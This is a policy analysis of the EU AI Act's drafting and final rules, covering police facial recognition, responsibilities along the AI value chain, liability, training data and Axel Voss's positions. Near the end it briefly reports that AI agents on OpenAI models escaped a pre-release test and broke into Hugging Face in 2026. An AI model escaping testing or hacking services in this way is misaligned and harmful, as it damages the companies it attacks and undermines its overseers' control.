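The member states had never wanted a full ban. Their negotiating position of late 2022 used almost the same wording as amendments 1266 and 1280, including the threats to critical infrastructure and the five-year offences. The EPP had lost in Parliament, but its demands remained under negotiation in the trilogue because governments shared them. In the deal of December 2023, Parliament's negotiators accepted exceptions and obtained tighter conditions for them.

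Article 5 of the final Act allows the police to use live identification in public places only where this is strictly necessary:

- to search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to find or identify a person suspected of one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or terrorism, if national law punishes it with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

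The final Act's provision on suspects is narrower than the Commission's proposal and much narrower than amendment 1280. For example, fraud is on the European arrest warrant list but is not one of the 16 offences in the Act. The Act still requires threats to life to be "imminent". It mentions critical infrastructure only in a recital, which says that serious disruption to it can itself endanger life.

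The conditions are also stricter than in the 2021 proposal. Each country decides whether to allow live identification and must pass a law before police can use it. The police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. It needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an urgent case it may start without authorisation but must apply within 24 hours, and if refused, it must stop and delete all the resulting data and output. It must report each use to the national market surveillance and data protection authorities. Nobody may take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the software's output.

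Parliament's version would have banned live biometric identification by anyone, including private firms. Article 5 as adopted bans it only for law enforcement, so data protection law is the main restriction on a shop that scans its customers' faces.

### A missing child at a railway station

A seven-year-old disappears near a large station at four in the afternoon. The police have a recent photo and want software to search the live video from the station's cameras and from three others along the line.

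The police could have run this search under the 2021 proposal if their country had passed the necessary law. Because the case was urgent, they could have started at once and asked for authorisation during or after the search.

Amendment 1373 would have changed little here. The police would have had to apply promptly for court approval and switch the software off if the court refused. The EPP's 2023 plenary amendments also covered the case, since they included missing people. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish EPP member, said in the debate that such uses would need a court decision.

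Under Parliament's 2023 text, the live search would have been illegal, however strong the evidence that somebody had taken the child. Officers could have watched the screens themselves, but they might not have been allowed to run the software even on the afternoon's recordings. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) summarises the exception for recorded footage as the prosecution of serious crimes with a judge's authorisation. Parliament's text limited the exception to crimes that had already taken place and were on a list in the EU treaties. That list includes trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children, but not kidnapping as such. The exception would not have covered a child who had wandered off, and might not have covered a kidnapped child. This is the weakest point of Parliament's position, and the EPP could have made more of it.

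The final Act allows police to search for a missing child, or a missing adult with dementia, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. They can start the search before applying to the court, as long as they apply within 24 hours. They may use the software only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, so they can't add people with outstanding arrest warrants to the watch list while the cameras are on. This largely meets Breyer's objection, at least for this kind of search.

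In an urgent case, police may start a search before registering the biometric identification system, but not before completing a fundamental rights assessment. They also can't lawfully start one in a country that has no national law authorising such searches.

### Recorded footage and national practice

The final rules on recorded footage were much looser than those Parliament had proposed. Article 26 lets the police search recorded footage for someone suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, with no minimum sentence. They need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after starting the search. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption covers one of the most common reasons for such a search, identifying someone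 caught on a security camera.

Svenja Hahn, Renew Europe's negotiator, criticised the late changes to this part of the text. She had told the plenary in June 2023 that biometric surveillance of public places was known from China and had no place in the EU. Her complaint has some force, because recordings can reveal nearly as much as live video. Police can use them to learn who attended a demonstration, which doctor a person visits and whom that person meets. The argument for the changes is that a search of recordings usually starts from a particular crime, whereas live cameras check everyone in case someone is wanted.

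The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules in Article 26 belong to the high-risk part of the Act and start to apply only in December 2027. Until then, the main rules on police searches of recordings come from data protection law and national law.

Hungary tested the line between live and retrospective identification within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament allowed Pride marches to be banned and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who commit minor offences, including attending a banned march. Attending a march is not among the 16 serious crimes, so live identification of the marchers would breach Article 5. But if the police photograph a crowd and run the pictures through a database afterwards, they can argue that the looser rules apply. The Act counts identification after a short delay as "real-time", to stop the police from avoiding the ban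 by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't specify how long a short delay is. Budapest Pride went ahead that June with a very large crowd, and the police later announced that they would take no action against those who attended.

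## Responsibility for AI systems and access to data

An AI product often passes through several companies. For example, a start-up might rent a language model from a large American firm, use it to build a program that ranks job applicants, and sell the program to an employer who never deals with that firm. If the rankings are biased, the law has to settle which of the three should have prevented the bias.

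The Commission's 2021 proposal placed most of the responsibility on a start-up that built a high-risk system on another company's pre-trained model. As the provider, the start-up would have had to check the training data for bias, although it had probably never seen the data and could not retrain the model. A recital said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate", but no article required them to.

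### Amendment 1976 and the supply chain

Voss's answer was amendment 1976, a new article on "responsibilities along the AI value chain". Under the text on Parltrack, a company would become the provider of a system that somebody else had built if it did any of four things:

- put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, unless a contract allocated the obligations differently;
- substantially modified a high-risk system or changed its purpose;
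- changed the purpose of another system so that it became high-risk;
- adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose.

In the first three cases, the original provider would no longer count as the provider. It would only have to give the new provider, on request, the "essential, relevant and reasonably expected information" needed to comply, and it could withhold trade secrets.

In the fourth case, the start-up would be the provider. If somebody might use the general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, its maker would still have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. It would also have to put the system through a conformity assessment, monitor it after sale and guard against foreseeable misuse. The start-up would handle logging and human oversight, which makes sense because both depend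 on how people use the finished product.

This is a good division of labour, since each company deals with what it can control. But the maker's obligations applied only "to the extent appropriate and feasible", and the amendment did not specify who would judge that. The exception for trade secrets is also a problem, because training data is what a model's maker is most likely to call a secret.

The last paragraph of the amendment exempted suppliers of software, including "general purpose application programming interfaces", the connections through which one program uses another. This could have undone much of the rest of the amendment, because OpenAI was already selling access to its models through such an interface in 2022. Voss probably had ordinary software tools in mind, but a model maker's lawyers would have had a reasonable argument that the exemption covered their client.

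Amendment 2037 would have made users "bear sole responsibility" for any use that departed from the instructions. If an employer used a program meant for ranking applicants to decide which staff to dismiss, it seems fair that the employer should answer for that. But the word "sole" could also have protected a provider that knew its customers were doing this, or one that wrote instructions too narrow for anyone to follow. It also fits badly with amendment 1976, which called for makers of general-purpose systems to plan for misuse. The final Act requires deployers to follow the instructions but does not make them solely responsible when they don't.

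### Was the EPP's proposal on foundation models adopted?

The proposal that Clune claimed to have got into the committees' text in May 2023 combined clear rules for foundation models with a framework for sharing information along the value chain, according to the EPP Group.

The EPP had raised the subject early. In her draft opinion for the industry committee, which the European Parliament (2022) published that March, Maydell asked for a relationship between developers and users that was "better aligned to their responsibilities along the value chain". This wording is vague, but amendment 1976 set out detailed obligations three months later.

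Parliament's 2023 text contained both things Clune mentioned. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) explains that the text expanded the obligations of companies along the value chain and added requirements for foundation models. The makers of these models had to give documentation and instructions to the companies that built on them, much as Voss had proposed.

The other obligations differed considerably. Amendment 1976 applied high-risk requirements to a general-purpose system if somebody might use it for a high-risk purpose, whereas Parliament's text set separate rules for all foundation models, regardless of use. Their makers had to involve independent experts and reduce risks to health, safety, rights, democracy and the environment, but they did not need the conformity assessment that Voss had wanted. Clune's claim therefore holds for information sharing and for the general idea of regulating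 these models, but most of the specific rules came from elsewhere, unless the EPP later made a closer proposal in private.

Even amendment 1976 was not entirely the EPP's own work. The member states' position of December 2022 has the same clause on trademarks and contracts and lists almost the same articles that general-purpose systems must comply with. Both texts probably drew on an earlier Council draft.

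The final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and inform companies that build on their models, with some exemptions for open-source models. Makers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 25 sets out who becomes a provider, and Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* shows that even the article's title is close to Voss's.

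Under the final Act, the start-up can therefore demand information about the model it rents. Amendment 1976 would also have required the model's maker to bring the model itself into line with the high-risk requirements, but the Act does not. On this point the EPP negotiator's proposal was, at least as written, stricter than the final law.

### What Voss carried in the legal affairs committee

Other members amended Voss's draft opinion for the legal affairs committee before the vote, so the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (12 September 2022) shows the positions he could get a majority to support rather than the text he would have written alone.

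The opinion has a different emphasis from his June amendments. It proposes that all AI respect a set of general principles, such as human oversight, privacy and fairness, and that providers, users and the people affected learn enough about AI to understand its risks. The final Act mentions the principles only in a recital. The AI literacy proposal became a binding article, which the Omnibus later softened.

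The opinion applies the same logic as amendment 1976 to open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. The Act would not cover an open-source system until somebody put it into service, and that person would then take on the provider's obligations. This is sensible, because a volunteer who publishes code can't know who will use it. The final Act also exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or need a transparency notice.

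The committee's description of general-purpose AI was less successful because it included any system on the market that needs further training or a model from another supplier. An image classifier that a hospital has to train on its own scans would count as general-purpose, even if it could only classify lung scans.

The opinion also proposed that the Commission consider, within three years, whether the EU needed a separate AI agency. Lawmakers instead gave the main EU-level role to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The question of an agency remains part of a review due by August 2031.

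### Compensation for harm

The obligations in the AI Act are owed to regulators. An authority can fine a company for breaking them, but the fine doesn't go to the person harmed. An applicant who misses out on a job because of a biased ranking has to sue for compensation, usually under national law, and may have to prove that somebody was at fault and that this caused the loss, which is hard when the evidence is inside another company's software.

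Voss was working on liability for AI before the Commission proposed the Act. In October 2020 Parliament adopted his report, which asked for a law making operators of high-risk AI pay for harm it caused even when they were not at fault, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was more cautious. Victims would still have had to show fault, but a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim proved a relevant fault that had probably influenced the system's output, the court could also have presumed that the fault had influenced it, unless the company showed otherwise. Using a system against its instructions was one such fault.

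Voss became Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive. Kroet (2025), in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, reported that he had only begun work on it in February 2025, the month the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal. Voss called the planned withdrawal a "strategic mistake". The Commission said it foresaw no agreement, which is odd given that Voss had barely started.

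Voss argued that without common rules companies would face 27 different national systems, and that the uncertainty would suit large technology firms better than small ones or victims. His support for liability also fits his wish for lighter obligations, since there is less need to check everything in advance if companies know they will have to pay for the harm they cause. But his plan to let providers discard their documents after three years would have weakened liability claims, because a victim might well sue later than that.

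Opponents of the directive objected mostly to its timing. The EU had just revised its product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. The new version expressly includes software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The AI Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply either, so nobody could know what gaps would remain.

However, there was already a visible gap, because product liability covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job or a refused loan. EU equality law helps rejected job applicants a little, because once they show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But applicants first need those facts, which they could have obtained under the directive's disclosure rule.

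On 20 May 2025 the internal market committee (IMCO) voted 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the AI liability directive. Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* gives no breakdown by group. The Socialists, the Greens and the Left hold about a third of Parliament's seats, and committees roughly mirror the whole, so those three groups together would have had about 15 votes. If the 15 votes against the opinion were theirs, most of the EPP members in IMCO voted against Voss's position.

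Opposition to Voss from his own party is clearer in the Commission. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, belongs to Voss's German party, the CDU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who had to defend the withdrawal, was an EPP member of Parliament until 2024. Members of the legal affairs committee questioned her about it at length, and she was "evasive", according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

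### Data for training AI

The Commission wanted the data used for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but no large data set is free of errors. If a company trains its program on 200,000 old job applications, some will contain wrong dates or lies.

Amendments 1674 and 1725 would have required providers to make their "best efforts" to ensure that the data were sufficiently accurate, relevant and representative. This avoids the impossible standard, but it goes too far. If nearly all of the 200,000 applications came from men, the program may rank women badly, however hard the provider tried to find better data. The final Act is better because it requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", but still requires them to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

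Voss also wanted to add some protections against bias. Amendment 1726 would have added criteria for judging data that the Commission had not proposed, including whether a system that allocates jobs or other opportunities minimises differences in outcome between demographic groups. Lawmakers did not adopt the amendment.

Two of his smaller data amendments were more successful. Amendment 1743 let companies use certified outside services to check their data, and a recital of the final Act repeats the idea in nearly the same words. Amendment 1745 allowed a contract to make the user responsible for breaches when only the user holds the data. Parliament included this almost unchanged in its 2023 text, but it was dropped in the trilogue.

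### Personal data

Old job applications are also personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use them only on certain legal grounds. One is the company's "legitimate interest", which it has to weigh against the interests of the people concerned.

Amendment 1733 would have made it lawful to use personal data to train or test AI in order to meet the Act's requirements, if the use served one of six objectives. It would have counted as a legitimate interest or as a compatible new use of existing data. Some of the objectives were narrow, such as protecting somebody's life, but another, the "functioning of the internal market", could describe almost any product on sale in the EU.

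Voss's best argument is that the Act itself creates the need for data. A provider can't show that its system works for older applicants without data about older applicants. A provider that is unsure whether it is allowed to use such data may test less, or train its system outside Europe.

The privacy objection is that people who applied for a job did not expect their applications to train a commercial product, and the amendment would have left them with less chance to object. Voss went further in a proposed recital (623). If training required data collected for another purpose, the new use would count as compatible with the original one as long as the company did not pass the data to anyone else. That condition gives some privacy protection but favours companies that already hold a lot of data. A large platform could reuse its data, while a start-up with none would gain nothing, contrary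 to what the EPP wanted for small firms.

The drafting had problems too. One of the six objectives concerned the work of tax and customs authorities, but under the GDPR public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their tasks.

Parliament took the opposite approach. Its 2023 text on EUR-Lex added recital 2a, which begins with AI's reliance on large volumes of data and bases the Act partly on the right to data protection. The final Act gives no general permission to train on personal data. In November 2025, the Commission returned to the idea in a separate bill, which would state in the GDPR that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. This proposal was more cautious than amendment 1733 because it kept the weighing of interests.

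### Sensitive data and bias

The GDPR sets stricter rules for data on ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters than for other personal data. This makes it harder to prevent discrimination. For example, a start-up needs to know which applicants are Black to find out whether its program ranks them lower.

The Commission's proposal already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. Amendment 1738 made the permission firmer by replacing the Commission's "may" with "will have a legal basis and necessary exception". It also added safeguards, such as access controls and rules on erasing the data.

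Opponents of a broad permission can point out that somebody could steal a file of applicants' ethnic origins, or that the company could find other uses for it. The final Act therefore allows companies to use such data to correct bias only in exceptional cases, when other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The company may not share the sensitive data and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

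The 2026 Omnibus widened this exception well beyond what Voss had asked for in 2022. It now covers AI systems that are not high-risk, according to the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text. Parliament's earlier position, passed by 569 votes to 45, also included deployers, so that an employer could check a program it had bought. Parliament said at the time that members had added safeguards to limit this to cases where it was "strictly necessary".

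A good reason for the extension is that a system can discriminate without being on the high-risk list. But it also means that many more companies may hold sensitive data, including some with no obligation to check for bias.

### Copyright and generative AI

Voss took a stricter line with AI companies on copyright. He was rapporteur for a Parliament report on copyright and generative AI, and his draft of June 2025 called for companies to disclose which protected works they had used for training and to pay the people who made them. If a company did not disclose this, the law would presume it had used the work. Parliament adopted a version of the report in early 2026, but it is not binding. The report is hard to reconcile with amendment 1976, which had let model makers withhold trade secrets even from their own customers. The EPP Group's *Europe must put human creativity at the heart of its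 AI ambitions* also argues that artists must be able to keep making a living from their talent.

### Voss's criticism of the Commission in 2026

Voss began telling the Commission what to fix in the AI Act before it became law. Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024) reported that many EPP members disliked the final compromise and that he suggested remedies for its weaknesses a week before the vote.

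By September 2026, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Voss was worried about safety. He said on a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises his remarks.

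He also found von der Leyen's State of the Union speech that month too unambitious on digital policy. She had said that Europe need not develop the most advanced AI to benefit most from it, and had announced plans to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*).

His view of the technology had apparently changed. In June 2022 he had proposed a recital (366) stating that AI systems were "not self-governing" and "obey the commands of operators".

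The criticism is partly fair. Uuk notes that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. But the Office took charge of enforcement only in August, after the break-in, and the Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model. OpenAI's models had escaped from such a test. Officials could not have closed this gap by acting faster, because the exemption is in the law itself, which Voss helped to negotiate.

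Voss also complained that the Commission had neglected AI liability since the start of its term. The break-in illustrates why that matters, because the new product liability rules compensate only individuals, so a company hacked by AI agents can't use them. The withdrawn directive would also have covered companies, though they would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. Other members of Parliament have since proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act.
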